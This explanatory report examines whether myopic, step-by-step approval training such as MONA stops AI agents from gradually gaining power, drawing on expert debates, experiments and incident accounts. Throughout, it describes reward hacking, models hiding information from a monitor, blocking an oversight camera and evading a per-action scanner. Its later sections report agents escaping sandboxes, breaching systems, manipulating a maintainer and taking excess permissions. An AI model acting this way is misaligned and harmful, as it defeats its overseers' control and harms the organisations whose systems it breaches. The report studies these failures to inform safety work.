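Shah agreed with Ngo that approval is harder to give than reward when the reward is correct, and that myopic training needn't make an agent think only about the present. His main defence was that small errors in approval rarely reward a catastrophe, whereas small errors in a reward function often do, because simple reward functions tend to make power useful. That premise has wide support. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, for example, describes power-seeking as a nearly universal consequence of goal-directed optimisation. Shah's example was a simulated racing boat that went round in circles because that earned points. A person rating the boat's actions would not have approved of the circling. Likewise, he said, an overseer who sees the agent trying to take over the world to get more berries will disapprove, and the agent will stop.

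Suppose the second basket in the berry example is badly made, so that the agent would collect only 1.05 berries a step with it. Building is then worth 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45, and the agent should keep picking, which is worth 10. If a faulty reward function counts 1.5 berries a step instead of 1.05, building appears to be worth 13.5 and the agent builds. If the overseer instead overrates the single act of building by the same 0.45, she rates it 9.9, and the agent still keeps picking. The reward error adds up to about 4 because it recurs at every step, whereas the approval error occurs only once.

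So far this favours Shah, but Ngo's overseer bases her rating on the future she imagines. If she imagines 1.5 berries a step, she rates building at 13.5 and makes the same error as the faulty reward function. Myopic training keeps the agent from adding up her mistake over time, but her rating already includes that total.

Shah and Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can give approval without estimating consequences. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes. Shah thought that they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict outcomes only in new situations. He pointed out that most people reject killing one person to save five others with the victim's organs, and that they probably don't reach that judgment by predicting outcomes.

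The pipeline manager can judge in either way. He can refuse the request for the reviewer's seat because programs shouldn't approve their own budgets, and that rule protects him even if he can't think of a specific harm. Or he can ask whether the seat would get requests through faster, which it would. Requests mostly describe benefits, which makes him more likely to judge in Ngo's way.

Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than she is will probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid this by making the overseer stronger than the agent. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge, who oversees one debater with the other's help. Ngo had already remarked that the judge in a debate about which action to take would benefit greatly from seeing the outcome.

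Shah also suggested that the overseer could wait until the whole trajectory had ended before rating each step separately. This would make rating easier, but Ngo thought it would bring back the original danger. If the first ten steps trick the overseer into thinking that the eleventh situation is wonderful, she will look back and rate all ten highly, so they will be reinforced as they would be in ordinary training. A manager who looks back on a year of punctual reports and rates every budget increase highly is in the same position, even if nobody has tricked him.

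### Must the approvals line up?

Turner imagined two ways of training an agent to give him a fun day. In the first, the agent maximises a reward based on an imperfect measure of how much fun he has that day. He expected this agent to take over the world. In the second, the agent maximises his approval of each action, which depends on whether he thinks the action will lead to a fun adventure. He would approve some steps towards self-preservation, since a broken agent couldn't help him. But the agent could take over only if a long series of his more or less separate judgments added up to a dangerous plan. He thought this was possible but wasn't convinced it was likely.

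Ngo answered that the judgments aren't independent. Turner asks each time whether the step will lead to a fun adventure, so a mistake about what makes for a fun adventure affects every answer. If a plan needs 20 mistaken approvals and each has an independent chance of one half, it gets all 20 about once in a million attempts. If all 20 rest on a single mistaken belief that Turner has a one-half chance of holding, it gets them half the time.

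Turner then asked why the resulting behaviour would be power-seeking, since an agent could learn to manipulate its overseer into giving good ratings without gaining much power. Ngo replied with his argument about competitive agents, that an overseer who rates steps by their contribution to valuable situations will rate gains in power highly. Turner realised that he had been thinking about agents that reason short-sightedly, while Ngo meant agents whose training is short-sighted. He identified one remaining disagreement, over whether a reward function could penalise unauthorised power as well as approval can, but said he had no time to go into it. He also wrote that maximising the approval people would actually give might lead to short-term manipulation but not to long-term power-seeking.

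Each of them seems right about a different kind of power. Turner's long series of errors is necessary for a plan that the overseer would reject if she understood it, such as gradually disabling her ability to switch the agent off. Some steps in such a plan will look odd and get poor ratings. But budgets, logins and spare computers are each useful by the overseer's own sensible standard, so she can approve all of them without misjudging any single step. Together they may still give the agent more power than she would have granted in one request, and the agent could then use that power for the first kind of plan.

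### Demski's reading

Demski thought that labels such as "myopic" obscured the real dispute. Calling training myopic just because it doesn't add up feedback over time means little, since a far-sighted system could produce the ratings. A second system trained on those ratings one step at a time would behave much like the first. Up to this point he agreed with Ngo.

Demski also thought one of Shah's points was worth keeping. An agent that learns directly from a person's approval gains nothing by building equipment that would later help it fool that person, while an agent that plans for future approval might expect to gain a great deal from it. He concluded that a useful definition of myopic training should cover exactly those methods in which small errors in the feedback rarely lead to huge errors in the outcome.

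Demski illustrated the difficulty with HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The final answer suffers little if the copies make unrelated mistakes, but it suffers a lot if one copy's wrong idea about human values feeds into many of the others, even though each copy still answers just one question. He said he didn't know how to turn this into a definition. His test is probably a better one for the pipeline manager than asking whether training is myopic. Random misjudgments of single requests would pass it, but a fixed belief that more access means better service would not.

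### Short-sighted training, far-sighted agents

Myopic thinking means choosing actions without regard to their long-term consequences. Ngo, Shah and Demski all doubted that myopic training would produce it. In the berry example, an agent could learn to build a second basket for either of two reasons. It might work out that two baskets lead to more berries and that the overseer will therefore rate building highly. Or it might simply learn that building gets high ratings when there is only one basket. The ratings reinforce both kinds of learning equally. The difference may appear only when the agent comes across some other source of berries that no overseer has rated. The first agent could then use the same reasoning to see its value.

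Carlsmith reaches a similar view in his report on scheming, which asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. He thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the current training episode ends, even if each episode is short and only the feedback aims at the long term. Training also creates pressure in the other direction, because feedback can't reward an agent for caring about events that the feedback never reflects, and it lowers the rating of an agent that sacrifices today's performance for some distant benefit. But this pressure works only where today's rating and the distant benefit conflict. A larger computing budget helps the pipeline agent with tonight's jobs and with anything it might want next year, so training on tonight's rating doesn't discourage the agent from seeking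 the budget for either reason.

Evan Hubinger, who also joined the 2020 discussion, cared much more about myopic thinking than myopic training, because he saw myopic thinking as a protection against deceptive agents. He proposed training a model to imitate an idealised overseer such as HCH, so that the feedback measures only how close the model's output is to the overseer's, not the output's consequences. Such a model would build a second basket only if the overseer would. Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation didn't apply to this proposal, but doubted that imitation could compete with other training methods.

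In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, a supporter of approval-based training suggested that even ordinary reinforcement learning shouldn't encourage secret power-seeking unless it brings a benefit within the period a reward covers, which was still short. Byrnes, who was talking mainly about future AI systems that learn more as brains do, replied that nothing ties the length of a plan to the length of training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who had a 30-year career plan. Byrnes had also raised a secondary concern that training might accidentally produce long-term aims even when it seems bound to produce only short-term ones. The supporter accepted that this might happen but not that it doomed the approach, and Byrnes agreed and edited his article to make that clearer. Another participant expected the period a reward covers to grow to a year or even ten years, because many of the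 most valuable tasks take that long.

### How the overseer works out a rating

Shah later helped design a training method that puts his side of the argument into practice, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*: Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns only from the rating of its current step, but that rating includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The method aims to prevent reward hacking (earning high reward through behaviour the designers didn't want) that takes several steps, and it did so in three small test environments. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes says the idea is the same as a proposal that Holden Karnofsky had discussed earlier and credited mainly to Christiano.

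A proof by Farquhar and colleagues confirms part of Ngo's case. If the overseer's forecasts are ideal, the agent learns behaviour that is also optimal under the ordinary reward. They present this as an advantage, because the method need not sacrifice performance. In the berry example, it means that the agent builds the basket. They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. Both results can hold because an agent with no incentive to control the future will still gather resources for later use if its present rating depends on doing so.

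Much therefore depends on how the overseer makes her forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the step would help her if she finished the task herself. If she can carry only one basket, a second is useless to her, so she rates building one at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and picking at 10, and the agent never builds. This rule gives the agent no credit for power that only the agent could use, but it lowers output by 8 berries.

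Under the next method, the overseer asks how useful the step will be if the agent carries on with the task, and she now rates building at 18. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. They still consider it quite safe because the overseer has to see why a step helps. That guards against strategies she can't understand, but not against the agent gaining a larger budget, since anyone can understand why that is useful. The methods further down the list base her rating on a prediction market, then on simulations, and finally on what actually happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

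In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) put Ngo's objection to David Lindner, one of the method's designers. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, which includes propaganda in favour of AI. The predicted propaganda persuades her, so she rates the paragraph highly and reinforces the plan to manipulate her. Ngo considered the reply that her predictions would be too vague to persuade her. He said they would then also be too vague to train an agent to build a rocket, because she would have to see months in advance why particular nuts and bolts were the right ones.

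Lindner agreed that such manipulation could be optimal under myopic training, but thought an agent was much less likely to learn it. Training changes an agent gradually, and the early moves towards such a plan would themselves have to earn good ratings. Filan replied with the example of an agent that makes chemicals and happens to make one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer foresees that she will like it, so she approves it now. Each slightly stronger version gets a slightly better rating, and the agent never has to plan anything. Lindner did not object to the example, but said the issue was how often such cases would arise.

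In Filan's analysis, the danger arises when the overseer foresees a good result but not the bad way the agent will reach it. If she doesn't foresee the result, she gives no credit for it, and if she foresees both, she disapproves. Lindner thought this partial foresight unlikely for a person judging alone but more likely with a prediction market, where some traders might foresee the high reward without anyone asking how the agent would get it.

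The middle range looks much more common for gains in power. The pipeline manager can easily foresee that the shared login will stop the jobs failing at night, but its drawbacks are much harder for him to see. In Filan's other, similar example, an agent sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some goal, and the overseer could correctly predict that it would succeed without knowing how. Lindner replied that by approving the setup, the overseer would in effect approve in advance whatever the company or program did to reach the goal. He said that anyone who designs an approval signal has to avoid this, and that his team had no general way to do so.

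## What have experiments with step-by-step approval shown?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from tests of MONA, the training method that Shah helped design. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in January 2025, and it appeared later that year at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. In their main experiments, they gave two agents the same ratings and varied only whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step.

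### The two objectives

Suppose an agent is about to take step i of a task that ends at step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(i) + γ · r(i+1) + γ² · r(i+2) + ... + γ^(T−i) · r(T)

Here r(i) is the reward for this step, the other terms are the rewards the agent can expect later, and γ is the discount factor from the berry example. MONA favours the action that maximises

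r(i) + A(i)

A(i) is the overseer's forecast of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She has to make this forecast without seeing what the step led to.

Suppose the data pipeline's agent can either ask for a seat on the reviewer list or tidy up an old job. Neither gives an immediate reward, and the manager's forecasts are 1 for the seat and 2 for the tidying. The seat would also let the agent approve ten of its own requests later, each worth 1. With no discounting, ordinary training credits the seat with 1 + 10 = 11, so the agent learns to ask for it. MONA leaves out the later rewards, so the agent learns to tidy up. But if the manager forecasts 3 for the seat because requests are piling up, the MONA agent also learns to ask for it.

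The theorem that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards relies on a diagram of which quantities affect which. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when that quantity lies on a path from its action to something that counts as reward. In ordinary training, the path from action i runs through every later situation to every later reward. Under MONA, it includes only the situation the action immediately produces, the reward r(i) and the approval A(i). The agent still has an incentive to win approval for the current step by making its request sound better than it is. The theorem also covers only incentives, and an agent may learn to do things it has no incentive to do.

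Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, where at least two steps were jointly necessary for that total but individually insufficient. The shared login and the reviewer's seat fit this definition, since the agent needs both to approve its own budget. The hundred 3% rises fit it badly, because each one gets jobs done sooner and earns a good rating whether or not another follows. If approving them was a mistake, each approval was a separate single-step mistake, which MONA does not address.

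### An agent that marks its own work

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the same model rated the test cases for validity and correctness, but was not told to rate how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own test cases it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

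After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test case ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good test cases. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

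The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They suspect this subtly changed what the agent tried during training.

When Filan interviewed Lindner, he asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial test cases too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner's main explanation was that the rating model probably somewhat favored thorough tests, even though its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. He thought this was realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests a bit odd. His team hadn't tried a rating that measured only correctness. So the good result probably depended partly on the overseer's mild, unstated bias against the first step of the hack. The pipeline manager case has the opposite bias, because a bigger budget looks helpful from the start.

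The agent could also cheat within the second step by writing a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer. Lindner said this sometimes happened, and that the length penalty was meant to prevent it.

### Loans and nationality

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The researchers labeled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then reversed a random 30% of these labels. They then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Nationality therefore predicted the label perfectly, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

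The agent first summarised the application, and another copy of the model deducted reward for any hint of nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In five runs, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so the wording of its summaries was letting nationality influence the decision. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

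The monitor may not have caused the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still passed the information on indirectly instead of mentioning it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

They also tested whether the trick needed two cooperating steps by giving the agent's summaries to an unmodified copy of the model. Early in training, the copy decided nearly as well as the agent, so the trick depended mostly on the summaries. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to use the hints in its own summaries. By the paper's definition, the early trick was closer to a single-step hack.

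### The camera

The third experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera watching the hole. The agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and the camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera's view with a box could get both boxes into the hole and receive both rewards.

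For the forecast, the researchers worked out a policy that pushes in one box and stops, then rated each move by the reward that policy could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that will never try for a second box, so the move earns no extra approval. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while an agent that planned over the whole game, up to 50 moves, blocked the camera.

They tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have learned to take turns winning at a very low price. Agents under ordinary training tried this and then switched to honest bidding, as did the MONA agents. Since ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it, and the researchers reported the results in an appendix as inconclusive.

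### Worse forecasts and longer horizons

The researchers also used the grid to vary how many moves ahead the agent optimised, which they call the optimisation horizon. A horizon of 1 gives MONA, and a horizon of 50 gives ordinary training. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from the positions where doing so took the fewest moves.

With random errors added to the forecasts, the agent with a horizon of 1 often failed to push in any box. A longer horizon made up for the poor forecasts, and there was still a range of horizons long enough to finish the job but too short to cheat. Lindner put this range at roughly five to fifteen moves. It narrowed as the errors grew, and with very large errors the agent cheated more than it did with no forecast at all.

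In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe because the cheating took longer to earn a reward. Designers can count the moves on a grid, but the researchers point out that nobody will know how many steps a hack takes with real agents, so the horizon has to be a cautious guess.

This safe range depends on the hack being rewarded later than honest work. A larger computing budget helps the agent the same night, so a short horizon wouldn't discourage requests for more computing power without also discouraging the rest of the agent's job.

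Lindner told Filan that random error is fairly harmless because it rarely favours the first step of a hack. He expected systematic bias to be a bigger problem, though he doubted that people's biases would often reward preparation for reward hacking. Those biases might favour requests for money and access, however, given the lean towards approval described earlier.

The method failed when the forecast drew on results. In the loan experiment, the researchers stopped rating the summaries directly and instead had an unmodified copy of the model make a loan decision from each one, counting the reward for that decision as approval. Although the agent was still trained one step at a time, it soon learned to word its summaries to sway the copy, and nationality again determined who got a loan.

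This is the fourth of the six forecasting methods described earlier, in which the overseer completes the task in a simulation. The pipeline manager could do something similar for good reasons, trying out each request on a test copy of the pipeline and approving whatever got the morning reports out soonest. He would then be rating the result, and would approve anything that produced it, including a login with far too much access.

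### An independent extension

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited the camera experiment. In the data the DeepMind team released for a neural network version, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed this difference from the released data but did not retrain the networks at full length.

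Heath's experiment changed the overseer. The DeepMind experiment used forecasts from an exact calculation, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced them with simple statistical models, trained on examples to estimate how likely each move was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to cheating. The difference between the two estimates served as the approval. With the best of these learned overseers, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

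That is weak evidence for safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at almost everything has no chance to cheat. These agents trained for at most 3,072 moves, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. More training might have made them competent, or might have caused the cheating to return. The learned overseers also had examples of cheating to learn from, so this set-up doesn't test whether MONA works when the overseer can't recognise the hack, which is its main claimed advantage.

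### What this says about gains in power

None of the three main experiments measured whether an agent gained resources or access. The camera-blocking experiment comes closest, because the agent disables a check on its own behaviour. But the agent has no budget to enlarge in the grid, and blocking the camera gives it no advantage once the game ends.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which an agent whose task is to make a profit using a computer comes up with the idea of emailing ransomware. The company scans all outgoing code and catches the first attempts. If the company then uses the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. The researchers argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, even if the overseer hadn't thought of compression in advance, because compressing the code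 doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

The same reasoning applies to some ways of gaining power. If a step only makes a later gain possible, and the overseer sees no value in it, MONA gives the agent no reason to take it. For example, an agent would get no reward for quietly copying old passwords in case they became useful.

The shared login is different, because the manager can see a point in it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they can't prove MONA rules out any class of hack, because a step may pay off soon for one reason and prepare a hack for another. They also give an example of how unreliable the length of the horizon is as a guide. An agent chooses between two paths of three steps each, with rewards like these:

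| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, because 1 beats −1, and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the upper path. The one-step agent gets the best result by luck, and could just as easily get a bad one if the first step of a bad plan looked good on its own.

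The researchers expect such accidents to be rare, since a long plan that looks good and turns out badly is hard to find without searching for one. This seems right for blocked cameras and coded summaries, which are strange things to do, but much less so for money and access, which help with the current task as well as with any later plan.

MONA also can't remove aims that come from outside its training. A model may act on habits from earlier training, or on a character its developers gave it, even though nothing in the later training encourages it to. One of the camera experiments is somewhat reassuring. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training taught it to push in one box instead, in about as many moves as a fresh agent needed. But that agent blocked the camera openly during training, so low ratings could correct it. They would not have corrected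 an agent that waited until training was over to act on its plan.

Heath suggests several tests that would come closer to the question. In one, an automated security system that has to limit false alarms adjusts its alert thresholds a little at a time. Each adjustment is defensible, but after enough of them the system detects few attacks. Heath has not built this test. A version for power might replace the thresholds with a budget or a list of permissions, and record the total accumulated as well as the ratings.

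### What it costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't optimising the total. This was an advantage in the programming experiment, where the total was misleading, but it is a real loss where the reward is accurate. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts at first, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly, and an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

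Filan thought this example too pessimistic, because commentators did not dismiss the move as a blunder and Lee thought hard about it. Some opening moves discovered by Go programs look wrong until one plays on for about ten moves, but that is a short way to look ahead in a game of about 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's forecasts to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that MONA could produce agents well beyond human level, because people recognise a good research proposal more easily than they think of one. The paper proves a modest result in this direction. If the approval reflects what a given expert could go on to achieve after each step, the best MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

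Good forecasts also cost money. Lindner guessed that MONA saves some computing during training, but that the approvals would probably cost more than it saves.

For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to watch for reward hacking and fix it when they found it. They recommended MONA only for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect. A critic in an online discussion doubted that this would matter soon, guessing that the AI systems labs use to speed up safety research many times over would not have invisible long-term hacks. Lindner said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but when they started, language models explored too poorly for training over many steps to work. He thought it would already be much easier by mid-2025.

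### How big should a step be?

MONA protects only against hacks that span several steps, so its protection depends on what counts as one step. A step usually has a natural size, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. The paper recommends steps too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within one, and no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Lindner suggested using the largest step in which the agent can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. He gave the example of letting a research agent work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

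By this standard, chatbots already learn in roughly the MONA way. Lindner said that in the usual training from human ratings, people rate one response at a time and the model learns from that rating alone. Such training is known to produce sycophancy, where the model tells people what they want to hear, which it can do in a single response.

In an intermediate approach, the agent optimises its rewards over the next M steps and relies on the overseer's forecast for everything after that. The researchers expect a larger M to make agents more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, although the table shows that this doesn't always hold.

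The advice for preventing catastrophes is to keep steps small, but small steps make a build-up harder to see. Suppose the pipeline agent asks for a 3% rise eight times a month. If a step were a month's work, the manager would be rating a single rise of about 27%, and he might well object. But his rating would then reinforce everything the agent did that month, including an early request that was useful only because it made later ones easier. A longer step shows him more of the total but gives the agent more room to prepare things he doesn't notice.

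The manager could instead keep the steps small and review the agent's history before rating each one. MONA allows this because it forbids only forecasts based on what the rated step later caused. When rating the hundredth request, he would then know that it raises the pipeline's daily budget from $1,866 to $1,922, and that the budget started at $100.

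## Have AI agents been seen gaining power in this way?

There is less evidence for cases that more closely resemble the data pipeline case. Several agents have broken into systems they had not been given access to, and at least one has evaded an automatic check that examined one action at a time. For gains that a person approved one by one, there is little evidence beyond a measurement of how approvals accumulate in coding agents. A larger group of experiments tests the related question of whether agents seek more access than a task needs.

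### Gains that a person approved

*When Consent Outlives Context* measured the share of test actions that needed approval at the start but would later run without asking. After 64 ordinary tasks, that share had grown to only 12% in Codex and 11% in OpenCode. OpenCode reuses an approval only for the identical command, and Codex only for commands that begin the same way. Google's Gemini CLI remembers only which program the user allowed, and its share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Goose, another coding agent, applies an approval to the whole tool and reached 100% after one task.

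Of the four, Gemini CLI looks most like the data pipeline. Goose's jump comes from a single approval that covers far too much, which a user could in principle notice at the time. With Gemini CLI, each approval adds a modest amount, and the user never sees a total. But the tasks came from a benchmark, so the figures don't reflect how carefully real users choose what to approve. The agents also did nothing to cause the growth, which happened because the software stores approvals.

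Published cases of the full failure are hard to find. People write incident reports when something breaks or an agent violates a rule, and they have no reason to write one when every action in the log was approved. The shortage of cases is therefore only weak evidence that the failure is rare.

### Steps that each passed an automatic check

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes the clearest real case, involving a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting staff use it on a limited, monitored basis.

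In one scenario, the model was asked to solve a problem. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then got around the scanner, which examined one action at a time, and openly said so in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

Each step could look acceptable because the scanner checked each action alone and had no information about their overall goal. A person reading the model's own comments would presumably have stopped it. The pipeline manager, by contrast, sees each request in full and still finds it reasonable. So the case supports the claim that a sequence of actions can get past a check on single steps, but it doesn't show whether one could get past a careful human overseer.

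The model was trying to finish its task rather than gain lasting power, and nothing in the account suggests that it aimed to keep the access afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model obtained the solutions.

The same account describes a plainer breach during an internal evaluation. The model found a better way to train a small language model for a public speed contest. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, then submitted the result to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked them.

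OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these, which its existing tests had not caught. It restored limited access after building new tests from the failures, training the model further and adding a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the model still took a few actions that the company judged to be of low severity. In one case, a resource had gone missing, and the model began connecting to other machines under its owner's account. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines, and had no good reason to do either. This is the closest example in OpenAI's account to an agent widening its own access. The account is one company's description of its own model and gives a handful of examples with no overall count, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

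*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" for the general pattern, in which every call is authorised but the calls together exceed what anyone intended. The survey classes it as an attack, in which an outsider steers the agent. But a small calculation by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *CreepScope* shows that access can build up with no attacker and no misbehaviour.

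Yu and colleagues simulated twelve workflows of four to seven steps, in which the system granted each permission when the agent first needed it and never took any back. The agent finished with 5.5 permissions on average and had no further use for any of them, though the system had correctly allowed every call. The researchers also measured excess by counting the permissions the agent held but didn't need at each step, then adding up the counts. For example, an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, with a separate permission for each, has an excess of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The average excess across the twelve workflows was 13.

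If each of n steps needs a new permission, the excess is n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for a hundred steps. Real work reuses permissions, so the growth would be slower. These results follow from how Yu and colleagues set up the simulation, in which no person approved anything and no model chose the actions. They illustrate the pipeline's standing permissions but don't add an observed case of an agent gaining power.

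### Plain unauthorised access

There is much more evidence of agents taking access nobody granted them. Infosecurity Magazine discusses three incidents in an opinion article about keeping records of what agents do.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, got around them and opened files that weren't public. Services Australia, the agency responsible, heard about it on September 10. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got past the controls on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

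In the third incident, which occurred during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and made up identities to persuade the project's human maintainer to accept it. If he had agreed, the agent would have gained influence over the software with human approval. But it needed only one approval, which a better-informed maintainer would have refused.

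Unlike the pipeline agent, the agents in all three cases broke a rule. The Australian case is still somewhat relevant to the pipeline, because an agent that bypasses a barrier to finish a piece of research would probably also request wider access if it had a form for doing so. Such a request would leave no incident to investigate.

### Do agents take more than a task needs?

Researchers first measured power-seeking by language-model agents mostly in invented settings. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) scored the power that agents gained in text games. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the agents of 2026 run commands on real computers. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) still draws on its definition, and defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task needs.

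In one study, researchers put seven models in charge of a Linux computer in a closed environment and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs. One job was to create a user account with read-only access to the system's logs. A model that also gave itself full administrator rights would count as seeking power. Each model worked through the same ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A language model flagged 51 of them (1.8%) as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for one Grok model to about 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, because it finished a task and started the next one in the queue without instructions.

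Threatening to shut the models down if they failed too many tests did not raise the rate of power-seeking. The models sought power more often when they struggled for longer, in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer. Azarm and colleagues tested models from 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI's account suggests that newer ones keep trying for longer, so the average rate may not stay low.

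For the question of small approved steps, the study's averages matter less than how Azarm and colleagues set up the judging model. They tuned it not to flag unneeded use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. This was sensible, since it would otherwise have flagged much ordinary work. But a pipeline agent accumulates the kind of unneeded access that everyone regards as normal, so this test would have missed it.

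In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents tasks with both an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could scale the service back and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to submit a job before a deadline and could do so under a more powerful account than the one it had been assigned. Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, and the rules forbade the shortcut in five of them.

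Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these, and the other eight took it in roughly 2% of their runs. Blocking the official route had the biggest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The shortcuts range from taking resources to tampering with shutdown controls, so the overall rate covers more than resource-taking.

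The figures are far higher when researchers count any access broader than necessary. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 scenarios, each with six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

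Yang and colleagues also made the narrow tools fail occasionally with connection errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 tried a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35, although a third narrow tool was still available. The pipeline got its shared login in much the same way, when jobs kept failing at night and wider access was the most readily available fix. An engineer might well do the same after two failures, which is partly why an overseer would approve it.

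In *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models read instructions for a type of task and then chose from a list of more than fifty tools. Ten models went beyond the smallest sufficient set of tools in 44% to 61% of 1,543 requests. This standard is strict, since even one fairly harmless extra tool counts. The models also only named the tools and did not use them. *SNARE* (2026) tested agents in action and reports that coding agents did something unauthorised in 19.51% of harmless tasks. However, its scenarios were written to draw out such behaviour, and many unauthorised actions, such as deleting a file, give an agent no extra power.

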